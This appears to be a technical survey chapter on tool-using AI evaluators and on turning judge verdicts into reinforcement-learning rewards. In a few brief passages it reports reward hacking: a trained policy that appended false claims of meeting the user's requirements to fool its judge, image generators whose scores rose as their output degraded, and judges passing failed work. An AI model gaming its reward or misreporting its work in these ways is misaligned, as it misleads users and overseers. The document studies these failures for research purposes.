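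The reasons are more directly useful when a model revises an answer. Wang and colleagues gave each judge's critiques to Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it to make only the changes requested in them. On HumanEval+, 87.2% of the revised answers passed when the critiques came from the judge that had learned from human feedback, compared with 82.3% when they came from the other judge.

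## Agentive evaluators: checking an answer with tools over several steps

A judge that reasons only in words can still make arithmetic mistakes, and it has no information about events after its training. An agentive evaluator can run a program or search for a source before judging the answer.

### From plan to verdict

The evaluator reads the prompt and the answer and plans what to check. It then writes a tool call, such as a search query or a short Python program, and stops. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the evaluator's text. The evaluator then makes another call or gives its verdict. Developers usually cap the number of calls to limit cost.

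*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) splits this loop into three stages. Given loan answer A, the evaluator would first list what to check: that the answer uses a monthly rate of 0.5%, compounds over 36 months, and reaches the final balance that follows. The prompt forbids it to judge correctness at this stage. In the second stage, it works through the list and can run `2000 * 1.005**36`, which returns 2393.36. In the last stage, it reviews the checks and marks A, which gives $2,360, as false. It judges B separately and passes it.

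The evaluator runs this whole process twice for each answer, once forward and once backward. The forward check starts from the question and tests whether each step follows from the one before. A's first step, that 6% of $2,000 is $120, is true, but the next one, that three years' interest is three times $120, leaves out the monthly compounding. The backward check starts from the final balance and works out what would have to be true for it to be correct. It could solve for the interest rate with `12 * ((2360/2000)**(1/36) - 1)`, which returns about 0.055, so a balance of $2,360 would need a rate of about 5.5%, but the question gives 6%. Zhang and colleagues added the backward check to catch solutions that read well but break one of the problem's conditions.

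Running code prevents arithmetic errors but not mistakes in setting up the problem. If the evaluator, like A, wrongly assumes simple interest, it will run `2000 * (1 + 0.06 * 3)`, get 2360 and approve A.

### Learning when to call a tool

Zhang and colleagues first trained their evaluator, a version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, by imitation. They had a language model act as the forward or the backward checker on solutions already known to be right or wrong, and kept only the transcripts with the right verdict. The evaluator learned from 15,000 of these. It then trained with GRPO on another 50,000 examples, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

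The transcripts include the tool's output, which the evaluator did not generate. Zhang and colleagues exclude this text from the loss in both stages. The output stays in the evaluator's context, but training does not make the evaluator more likely to produce it. If the loss covered the whole transcript, a correct judgement of the loan answers would raise the probability of the evaluator itself writing "2393.36" after a block of code. The evaluator could then memorise outputs, or learn to invent plausible results without running any code.

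A reward for the verdict alone may not teach an evaluator to use its tools. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, tried it on a judge with access to search engines. The judge wrote less, avoided searching and answered from memory, and its accuracy fell. They therefore add a bonus for choosing a suitable tool, but pay it only when the verdict is right:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + \mathbf{1}[\text{verdict is right}] \cdot \lambda \, R_{\text{tool}}$$

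The verdict term is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the tool term is 1 for a suitable tool and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. So the reward for a right verdict is 1.5 with a suitable search and 1 without, and the reward for a wrong verdict is 0.

The condition matters most on hard pairs. Suppose all five sampled judgements of a pair are wrong, but two include a suitable search. With the condition, every reward is 0, so training reinforces none of them. Without it, the two with searches would each receive a reward of 0.5 and an advantage of about +1.22, so training would reinforce wrong judgements. When Hu and colleagues removed the condition, the judge started searching excessively. Doubling the bonus while keeping the condition made no significant difference.

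Some evaluators use tools without a bonus for doing so. AgentV-RL's evaluator averaged 1.6 Python calls per solution, probably because it had first imitated transcripts containing such calls. Hu and colleagues relied on reinforcement learning instead of imitation, which they thought would tie the judge to fixed patterns.

### OpenReward and its synthetic pairs

OpenReward, the judge that Hu and colleagues trained, compares long answers to factual questions. It is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that can search Wikipedia, research papers on arXiv, and PubMed, a database of medical literature.

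Labelled pairs of long answers are scarce, so the researchers made their own. They had a language model write a question from a document. A language model then answered the question twice, with and without the document, and the answer written with the document counted as the better one. This gave them more than 27,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs without human labelling. The table shows accuracy on the test pairs.

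| Judge | Search | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No | 74.6 | 49.2 | 51.1 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 75.6 | 56.1 | 58.0 | 63.2 |
| RM-R1, 7B | No | 55.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 54.2 |
| RM-R1, 7B, further trained on the same pairs | No | 66.0 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| OpenReward, 7B | Yes | 93.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.3 |

OpenReward scored 23 points higher than an RM-R1 model trained on the same pairs, which suggests that searching helped a great deal. But the way Hu and colleagues made the bad answers probably exaggerates the benefit. The search tools cover the same kinds of source as the questions, so a search may find the document behind the better answer. The judge can then pick that answer just by comparing both answers with the document.

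A judge may also learn to spot some bad answers by their wording, without checking any facts. In one pair printed in the paper, an answer about classifying French literature begins with a statement that "the provided information does not discuss" the topic and that the answer will rely on the model's own knowledge. This is presumably the answer written without the document. RM-R1 gained 14 points from these pairs without using tools, so the answers' wording must carry some information about the labels.

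The labels also don't measure quality directly. DeepSeek-V3.1 preferred the answer labelled better in only 33% of the medical pairs without tools and 34% with them, when guessing would give 50%. It may have been misled by made-up claims stated confidently, or many of the answers written from memory may have been good despite their labels.

The training pairs therefore teach a judge to notice when an answer lacks a source. In reinforcement learning, a policy usually has the same information for every answer it writes to a prompt, so the differences between those answers are likely to be subtler.

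OpenReward's advantage almost disappeared on outside benchmarks. It averaged 78.5% across PandaLM and RewardBench, while RRM-7B, a thinking judge without tools, averaged 78.1% and was slightly ahead on RewardBench. However, OpenReward was trained on only 27,000 pairs, compared with 420,000 for RRM. It also beat RM-R1 by 8 points, even though RM-R1's training data overlap substantially with RewardBench. One likely reason for the small lead over RRM is that RewardBench's answers are shorter, averaging 93 tokens against about 600 in OpenReward's own tests, and so contain fewer facts to look up.

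OpenReward's preferences produced slightly better policies than RM-R1's. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 45.9% on three tests of knowledge and truthfulness before training, 47.1% after DPO on RM-R1's preferences, and 48.0% after DPO on OpenReward's. On the trivia test, however, the policy trained on RM-R1's preferences did better.

An evaluator that searches for evidence may still decide its verdict on other grounds. In one example that Hu and colleagues present as a success, the question is how foreign influences shaped Romanian culture. OpenReward searches Wikipedia and finds material on Slavic influences that fits answer A, but then picks A for being more detailed and specific, which it could have judged without searching.

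### AgentV-RL on mathematics

AgentV-RL's main tests use mathematics problems with known answers, so the labels are more trustworthy. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote 128 solutions to each problem, and every verifier chose from the same 128. AgentV-RL scored each solution by the probability it gave to "True", averaged over the forward and backward checks. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each verifier chose a correct solution.

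| Verifier | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao2023 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 8B, scalar | 53.8 | 87.6 | 39.7 | 36.7 |
| INF-ORM, 70B, scalar | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking, off the shelf | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B, process reward model | 70.2 | **95.4** | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| AgentV-RL, 4B | **79.0** | 93.3 | **57.4** | **53.3** |

On MATH500, AgentV-RL leads the off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B by 6.6 points. Zhang and colleagues emphasise its 25-point lead over Skywork's model, which learned general preferences. Qwen3-4B is a fairer comparison because it is the same size as AgentV-RL and can also reason before its verdict.

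The process reward model, which scores every step of a solution, did better than AgentV-RL on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, including with 32 and 64 samples. AgentV-RL did better on the harder sets, though on AIME24 it beat the process reward model by only two problems out of 30.

Python contributed only a small part of the improvement. Without it, AgentV-RL still scored 77.4 on MATH500 and 55.1 on Gaokao2023, which is 1.6 and 2.3 points lower than with it. Most of the improvement came from the training and from the planned checks in both directions. The evaluator often ran no code. The median number of calls was one when its verdict was right and zero when it was wrong.

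The method also worked outside mathematics. Its verdicts on LiveCodeBench programs were right 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several sources, AgentV-RL could search the web and was right 66.0% of the time, compared with 63.0% for an off-the-shelf model with 24 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues used their evaluator to choose and revise solutions but did not train a policy with it, so they did not test how well it would hold up as a reward.

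### Inspecting what an agent leaves behind

When a policy operates a computer, the record of its work may not show whether it succeeded. For example, a screenshot can show a "save" button but not the contents of the saved file. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes VAGEN, an evaluator for agents that use graphical interfaces. VAGEN gives a capable model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, tools to view earlier screenshots, run shell commands, run Python, and operate the mouse and keyboard.

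VAGEN first looks at the evidence that takes the least work to collect, which is the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent did. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and diagnoses because these may be wrong. If the outcome is still unclear, VAGEN looks at earlier screenshots, and it probes the machine itself only after that. For example, if the task was to buy a particular book and the final page only thanks the customer for the order, VAGEN can open the order history and read the title.

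Checking such a task is usually easier than doing it. As the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified, averaging 28.5 steps. As the verifier, it succeeded 83.1% of the time, averaging 17.4 steps. The comparison overstates the verifier's advantage, however, because a yes-or-no verdict can be right by luck. For an agent with a 55.9% success rate, a verifier that always answered "yes" would be right 55.9% of the time.

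VAGEN is better compared with a judge that sees only the recording. On a balanced set of successes and failures, VAGEN was 92.9% accurate and the judge 84.7%, according to a third-party summary of the first version of the paper by Cui and colleagues.

An evaluator that can click can also change what it is supposed to inspect, for instance by ordering a second book. When Cui and colleagues want several judgements of the same attempt, they limit VAGEN to read-only actions so that they do not have to restore the machine's state between judgements.

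Microsoft's Argos checks claims about images and video. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to give coordinates for the objects it mentions in its reasoning. Argos selects checks to suit each answer. For an image, one model finds the object and another traces its outline, and the policy is rewarded if its point falls inside. For a video, a model checks whether an event happens in the stated interval. Another model estimates how well the reasoning supports the final answer.

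As in OpenReward, the extra credit depends on the final answer being right. If the answer's accuracy is below a threshold, the reward is just that accuracy. Otherwise, it is a weighted average of the scores for accuracy, pointing and reasoning. Tan and colleagues found that even with carefully prepared training examples, the policies drifted back to answers with no basis in the image without Argos's checks during reinforcement learning.

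Argos is a borderline case of an agentive evaluator, since it chooses all its checks at once instead of using one result to choose the next. The first version of the paper was titled *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Agentic Verifier for AI Agents*, but the later term "adaptive" describes Argos better. Argos also has a loose rule for numerical answers, accepting anything within 5% of the reference. Loan answer A, which is 1.4% too low, would pass.

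### Rubric judges that run code

Language models read text in chunks and are unreliable at counting letters or words, so a judge may apply a sensible criterion and still reach the wrong verdict. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a college recommendation that contains the letter "p" at least 15 times. One answer has 16 and the other has 13. Rubric-ARM, which judges by reading, wrote the right rule but preferred the answer with 13 in every trial. ReVeR, the paper's own system, wrote the same rule, counted with a one-line program, and preferred the answer with 16 every time.

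ReVeR consists of two models with 4 billion parameters each. One writes a rubric from the user's request alone, and the other applies it to each answer separately. The judge decides which criteria need a program, such as a word limit, and which it can settle only by reading, such as relevance. The rubric also separates hard rules, which an answer passes or fails, from principles, which get a score from 0 to 100:

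$$S = h + \frac{\bar p}{101}$$

Here *h* is the number of hard rules that the answer satisfies, and *p̄* is its average score on the principles. The second term is always below 1, so good marks on the principles can never make up for a broken rule. Suppose the loan rubric has one hard rule, the correct balance, and two principles, explanation and layout. If A gets the balance wrong but scores 90 on both principles, its total is 0.89. If B gets the balance right and scores 20 and 60 on the principles, its total is 1.40, so B wins.

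Both models learned by imitating a stronger one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which judged each answer without seeing the competing answer or the preference label. Liu and Wang used the label only to decide which examples to keep, and they kept 73%. This avoids a problem DeepSeek had with its own critic, which sometimes skipped the critique when given the right answer as a hint.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded the rubric writer when its rubric led the judge to choose the preferred answer. This raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 69.1% but made the rubrics less like those of human experts. General qualities, such as accuracy, replaced explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish.

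Liu and Wang also trained policies with GRPO. Training with ReVeR raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's average over several tests from 53.9 to 57.4, whereas training with Rubric-ARM lowered it to 51.8. The policy trained with Rubric-ARM learned to end some answers by claiming to meet the user's requirements, and it did so in 56 of 541 answers on one test. Policies trained with ReVeR did this at most twice. Such a claim cannot change a program's word count, but Rubric-ARM's lack of tools does not fully explain the behavior, because a policy trained with Rubric-RM, which also judges without tools, made such a claim only once.

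### The same judges with and without access

A judge may not remember enough to confirm a release date given in an answer, but could find it on a web page in seconds. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much tools help a judge by testing the same models with and without them. Their benchmark has 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks in web research, file and database management, and office software. For all tasks except web research, they replayed the agent's actions so that the judge could inspect the final state of the machine.

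The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a judge's "success" verdicts that are right with the share of real successes it recognises. If half the attempts had succeeded, a judge that passed every attempt would score 67.

| Task | GPT-5 mini, without | GPT-5 mini, with | DeepSeek-V3.2, without | DeepSeek-V3.2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web research | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
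| Deep web research | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Word | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Excel | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Overall | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Access helped both models on every kind of task. The gains were largest on office work, but those tests had only 24 to 42 attempts each. A better model can also make up for a lack of access, as Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5 mini scored with them. In a smaller comparison, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 when it could inspect the files.

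The F1 scores don't show separately how often the judge passes failed attempts, an error that matters a great deal in reinforcement learning. Even with tool access, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 49% of the failed attempts at file tasks and 57% of those at database tasks. If it were used as the judge in training, it would reward about half of a policy's failures on file tasks. In deep web research, it passed more wrong results with tools (36%) than without (21%). Much of its improvement came from recognising successes more often.

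Most of the remaining mistakes happened after the judge gathered evidence. On file tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 misread the tool's output in 56% of its errors and drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence in another 37%. It failed to make a necessary call in only about 5%. In one file task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content to a new folder but left one copy of each where it was. The judge found every duplicate and considered the correct reading of the instructions, but it called the agent's reading "defensible" and passed the work.

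More reasoning did not reliably raise scores. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at its low reasoning setting, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. But allowing more rounds of interaction raised scores, especially when the original limit was very low.

### When tools do not help

A program can check that a letter to a landlord has fewer than 200 words and mentions the right address, but not whether it is firm without being rude. Results collected by Liu and Wang show this difference. The table includes TIR-Judge, which was trained with reinforcement learning to combine reasoning with code. The first two columns test whether judges recognise answers that follow explicit instructions, and the last two use general conversations.

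| Judge | Runs code | IFEval pairs | IFBench pairs | RewardBench, chat | RM-Bench, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, 32B | No | 60.2 | 60.8 | 94.7 | 73.9 |
| RM-R1, 32B | No | 63.2 | 58.6 | 95.3 | 74.2 |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | No | 70.8 | 65.9 | 89.4 | 69.2 |
| TIR-Judge, 8B | Yes | 83.0 | 68.4 | 78.3 | 62.3 |
| ReVeR, 4B | Yes | 83.3 | 75.9 | 85.4 | 65.4 |

The judges that run code score higher than the others on instruction following but lower on conversation. Size explains some of this, since the best judges of conversation have 32 billion parameters. But TIR-Judge scores 12 points higher than Rubric-ARM, which is the same size, on IFEval and 11 points lower on RewardBench's chat section.

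Giving a judge a tool may not be enough to improve it. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Python to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 judge, and its average on three benchmarks fell from 83.9 to 83.6. Adding rubrics, checklists and other guidance to its prompt lowered the average to 81.0. They also used the same Qwen model to run RewardAgent, an earlier system that tests checkable constraints with code and combines the results with a preference model's score. It averaged 76.3.

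Skill-RM gives the judge a written procedure instead, along with a library of rubrics, checklists, checking programs and rules for combining evidence. The judge opens only the items the procedure requires and records its evidence under each criterion. This raised the average to 86.2 without any training. Adding material for each test question, such as reference answers where the benchmark allowed them, raised it to 89.1.

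The 86.2 is only slightly higher than the 85.6 that Skywork's scalar model averaged on the same benchmarks with 8 billion parameters and no tools. Most questions in these benchmarks come without a source to consult or a machine to inspect, so an agentive evaluator has little chance to use its main advantage.

Search helps an evaluator only when it returns relevant evidence. OpenReward's copy of Wikipedia dates from 2018, so a true statement about anything more recent may look unsupported. The evaluator's instructions warn that retrieval is often imperfect and tell it to stop searching after two failed attempts. It then has to judge from memory, like any other thinking evaluator.

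A judge can also find the right information in an unreliable source. One AJ-Bench task asks for films that opened on the same day in China and the United States, with credible sources for the dates. For one film's Chinese release, the answer cites a YouTube video and a fan's Reddit post. A judge that follows the links may well find the right date, but it still has to decide whether a Reddit post is a credible source.

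## From verdict to training signal

A reward model can be good at picking the better of two answers and still be a poor source of rewards. Under GRPO, the policy learns from the differences between the scores in a group, so every answer needs its own score. A Bradley–Terry model supplies one directly, and two different answers almost never get the same score. A critic that scores answers from 1 to 10 often gives several of them the same score, and a critic that chooses between two answers gives no scores.

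A critic's greater accuracy may do little to improve the policy it trains. *RRC* trained a scalar model and a generative critic on the same preferences, and the critic was much better at picking the better answer. It then used each to train a policy, taking the critic's probability for its verdict as the reward. With 3-billion-parameter judges, the two policies scored 30.5% and 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a policy's answers with a reference model's.

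### Ties and tiny gaps

Suppose a critic scores four answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives these advantages:

| Scores | First three answers | Fourth answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 7, 7, 8 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 10 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

The tied scores in the first row produce no update. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this for any group with identical rewards. No update is right if the answers are equally good, but the critic's scale may be too coarse to separate them.

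The second row is more dangerous because one extra point has the same effect as the nine-point lead in the third row. If the critic would have given the fourth answer a 7 on another reading, the policy is learning from noise. Random errors partly cancel out over many prompts, but a consistent bias, such as giving long answers an extra point, does not.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. They studied image generators, whose reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores. During training, the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark, depending on the reward model. Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, would cut the fourth answer's advantage in the second row to 0.75, but Wang and colleagues point out that shrinking an update does not correct its direction.

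Right-or-wrong rewards largely avoid the problem. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes little. With fractional rewards, the standard deviation can be much smaller, and dividing by it can turn small differences in reward into large differences in advantage. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained recommendation models with a reward equal to the share of people who had named an item. After the division, one person's vote out of 40 could receive the same advantage as a unanimous choice. In one run, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point rose from 0.6 to 47. The paper treats this as a worst case, since another model trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its lists. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch also prevents small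 differences from being amplified this way.

Small gaps between scores are especially common in open-ended tasks, because a trained policy's answers tend to be similar. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a group of answers whose scores mostly fell between 0.8 and 0.9. When the judge scored the same answer again, the score changed by about as much as scores differed between answers.

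Rubrics can produce ties too, since answers that meet different criteria may earn the same total. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) replaces the points total with a reward based on item response theory, the statistics used in many standardised tests. This reduced ties and increased the share of reward variance that came from differences between answers to the same prompt by a factor of 1.2 to 2.2.

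The probability of the verdict gives a finer score for one-word critics, but it is less useful when a critic reasons first, because the reasoning usually determines the verdict before the critic writes it. *RRC* trained a critic to reason about single answers, and 88% of the resulting probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Two good answers might both get 0.99, even if the critic could easily pick the better one when given both.

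### Comparing every pair

One fix is to have the critic compare answers in pairs and use each answer's number of wins as its reward. A group of *m* answers has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 answers need 6 comparisons, 16 need 120 and 100 need 4,950. If the critic ranks four answers consistently, they get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, which GRPO converts to advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the critic gets the order of the top two wrong, their advantages swap and the other two advantages stay the same.

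Wang and colleagues used win rates of this kind to train their image generator. The generator improved by 5.84% overall on a benchmark they had built, and reward hacking became much less severe.

The critic's choices may form a cycle, which brings the ties back. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each answer has one win and every advantage is zero. *RRC* (ranking-based reward construction) handles this by asking the critic about each pair several times. Suppose A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The method accepts the most lopsided results first and discards any later one that contradicts them. It ranks A above B and B above C, drops the 5–3 result, and gives A two wins, B one and C none. Leaving out this step lowered the trained policy's AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter critic and 1.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

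Win counts from a consistent critic don't show how much better one answer is than another. Four answers get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins whether the best is far ahead or only just ahead. The paper plays down this weakness, arguing that rewards should reflect the size of these differences and that win counts do this naturally. If all four answers are equally good and the critic has to pick a winner each time, chance decides the order, but the policy still gets an update of about the usual size.

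### Anchor answers and tournaments

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of answers, so developers often compare each answer with a few fixed reference answers, called anchors, instead. In the second version of *RRC*, a frozen copy of the policy writes the anchors before training starts, and an answer's reward is the number of anchors it beats. Scoring *m* answers against *n* anchors takes *m* × *n* comparisons. For 100 answers and 8 anchors, that is 800 comparisons, while comparing every pair of answers would take 4,950.

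Anchors reduce the number of comparisons only when there are fewer than (*m* − 1)/2 of them for *m* answers, so they may not help with small groups. The main experiments used 8 answers and 8 anchors, which takes 64 comparisons, while comparing all the pairs would take 28. (The paper describes the all-pairs method as growing with *m* log *m*, but its own formula is quadratic.)

However, the policies did improve. This table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that reasons before answering and was trained with judges of the same size. MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge.

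| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Critic, probability of verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Critic, all pairs | 38.7 | 9.0 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Critic, anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Critic, all pairs, 8 votes each | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
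| Critic, anchors, 8 votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

Extra computation does not explain the improvement. With a 3-billion-parameter critic, the researchers averaged the verdict's probability over as many judgements as the ranking methods used. The policy trained on this average scored 30.1 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4 for ranking with all pairs and 35.8 for ranking with anchors.

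Eight to 16 anchors were enough, and with 256 the policy did no better or even slightly worse. The researchers prefer anchors from a frozen model because the standard then stays the same throughout training. But the policy may improve until all its answers beat every anchor. The answers then all get the same reward, and the policy can learn nothing more from these comparisons.

*ArenaRL* uses an answer from the current policy as its anchor, so the standard rises as the policy improves. The policy writes this answer by always picking the most likely next token. Comparing the other answers with the anchor gives a rough order, but does little to show which of two similar answers is better. The system therefore uses this order to seed a knockout tournament, in which the top seed first meets the bottom seed. An answer's reward depends on how far it gets. A group of *N* answers needs 2*N* − 2 comparisons,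 or 198 for 100 answers.

Zhang and colleagues tried several formats with groups of eight on Open-Travel, their benchmark of travel-planning tasks. The judge compared each pair twice, once in each order. The last column shows how often the trained policy's answers beat those of a strong closed model.

| Format | Comparisons | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 16.4 |
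| One anchor | 7 | 27.8 |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5 |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9 |

The seeded knockout gave almost the same result as comparing every pair, with half the comparisons. In the main experiment, it raised the win rate to 41.8%, while ordinary GRPO with separate scores left it at 16.4%. The gap overstates the benefit of ranking, because the tournament judge also read the policy's reasoning and tool calls, whereas the judge that gave separate scores saw only the final answers.

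### Training a critic to score answers separately

Another solution is to use pairwise data only to train the critic, which can then score answers one at a time. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing groups of scores. For each labelled pair, the critic writes four critiques of each answer, each ending in a score. A score for the preferred answer earns +1 if it is above the rejected answer's average, and −1 if not. A score for the rejected answer earns +1 if it is below the preferred answer's average.

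Suppose annotators preferred loan answer B. The critic gives B scores of 8, 7, 5 and 9 (average 7.25) and A scores of 6, 8, 4 and 4 (average 5.5). B's score of 5 is below A's average and A's score of 8 is above B's, so these two earn −1 and the other six earn +1. GRPO then makes the critiques that led to those two scores less likely. When annotators label one answer as much better, each score has to be on the correct side of the other answer's average by an extra point to earn +1.

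Song and colleagues also tried a reward that grew with the gap between the scores, and training collapsed. The critic could always increase its reward by pushing the scores further apart, even when they were already in the right order.

The finished critic lost little accuracy by judging answers separately. With 32 billion parameters, it averaged 77.1 on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 77.7 for a pairwise critic and 71.6 for a Bradley–Terry model. All three were trained on the same 21,000 pairs. The pairwise critic still scored higher on RM-Bench, 84.3 to 79.6.

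The critic scores answers on a coarse scale, so ties remain. It tied 8.2% of benchmark pairs when it judged each answer once, 2.3% when it averaged two judgements and 0.47% when it averaged eight. Averaging eight also raised the 32-billion-parameter critic's accuracy over four benchmarks from 77.2 to 81.4. If the benchmarks counted ties as errors, breaking them at random would have produced most of that gain, so the gain may be only weak evidence that the extra distinctions are accurate.

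The effect on policies is better evidence. Training with this critic raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy's score on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, from 47.9% to 54.0%. Training with the thinking judge RRM or a 27-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork led to lower scores. When the critic averaged four judgements of each answer, the policy reached 56.6% and also beat one trained with RM-R1. Without averaging, the critic made 8 judgements for a group of eight answers, while RRM made 32 comparisons because it matched each answer with four others.

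The score of a 14-billion-parameter policy rose from 53.3% to 65.0%. Training on rewards based on known correct answers had reached 66.6%, but with four times as much data. So on this kind of task, a critic without reference answers can be nearly as effective as a verifier that has them.

### Using the expected score

A critic that writes "7" may have been almost as likely to write "8". Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, keep this information by averaging over all the scores that the model might have written:

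$$r = \sum_{g} p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g)$$

Here *p*(*v_g*) is the model's probability for score token *v_g*, and φ converts the token into a number. If the probability is 0.8 for a 7 and 0.2 for an 8, the expected score is 7.2. The method labels its 20 score levels with letters so that each level is a single token. It needs no training. The final reward averages the expected scores over several criteria and repeated judgements.

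The four answers that scored 7, 7, 7 and 8 might have expected scores of 7.2, 7.4, 6.9 and 7.6. Their advantages would then be −0.29, +0.48, −1.45 and +1.26. The fourth answer still has the highest advantage, but the second answer's is now positive and the third's is by far the lowest. GRPO's division still enlarges small differences, so expected scores help only if their decimals reflect real differences in quality.

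Kwok and colleagues tested this on two attempts to speed up a slow database query. One agent checked that its new query returned the same results as the original, and the other did not check properly. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the pair 100 times:

| Score used | Right attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
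| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The judge detected the missing check but described it as minor, so it usually gave both attempts the same score. In reinforcement learning on this pair, the ordinary scores would lead to 12 correct updates and 88 empty ones, while the 20-level scores would lead to 77 correct updates and 23 wrong ones. The finer scale gives a better signal on average, but it also introduces errors that ties on the coarse scale had hidden.

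On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work in a command line, the ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of pairs. Averaging 16 judgements reduced ties to 5.5%. The expected score produced no ties, and one judgement using it was about as accurate as 16 ordinary ones. Using 20 levels instead of one raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%, and splitting a general question about correctness into three criteria gave 78.3%.

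These results seem to conflict with those of *RRC*, where averaged probabilities made a poor reward. Differences between the judges could explain this. The *RRC* critic was small, and its reward was the probability of a single verdict. Gemini is a much stronger model, and it spread its probability over 20 levels while evaluating both attempts together.

The expected score also helped to select finished work. GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of Terminal-Bench tasks with one attempt. Using the verifier to choose among five attempts raised this to 86.5%, while a perfect choice would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, three models solved 76.1% on average, and the best of them solved 76.8%. Using the verifier to choose among the three models' attempts solved 78.2%, only 1.4 points more than the best model, out of a possible 84.4%.

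To avoid comparing every pair of attempts, the verifier first compares them in a ring. Each attempt is compared with its two neighbours, appearing first in one comparison and second in the other. The verifier then compares each leader from this round with all the other attempts. With two leaders, 16 attempts need 45 comparisons instead of 120.

The gains in training were smaller. When Kwok and colleagues added the score to a reward for correct answers, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained on mathematics needed about 10% fewer steps to reach the same accuracy. On one robotics task, where the score tracked progress during each attempt, the policy needed about 1.8 times fewer steps and finished with a success rate of 76% instead of 69%.

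In mathematics, the score matters most when every answer in a group is wrong. If the other rewards are equal, giving the score a small weight does not reduce its influence, because the weight cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The wrong answer with the most convincing reasoning then gets a full-sized positive advantage.

### What a critique can add to a number

A policy can learn from numerical scores which of its answers was best, but not how to write a better one. If it uses simple interest in all four answers to the loan question, a rule-based verifier gives each a 0, and the policy learns nothing. A critique could include the correction that the interest compounds monthly. If the policy then revises the four answers and gets two right, GRPO has two successes among the eight answers to reinforce.

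*Critique-GRPO* (2025) trains a policy on first attempts and revisions at the same time. Across eight reasoning tasks, it consistently beat methods that used only numerical rewards.

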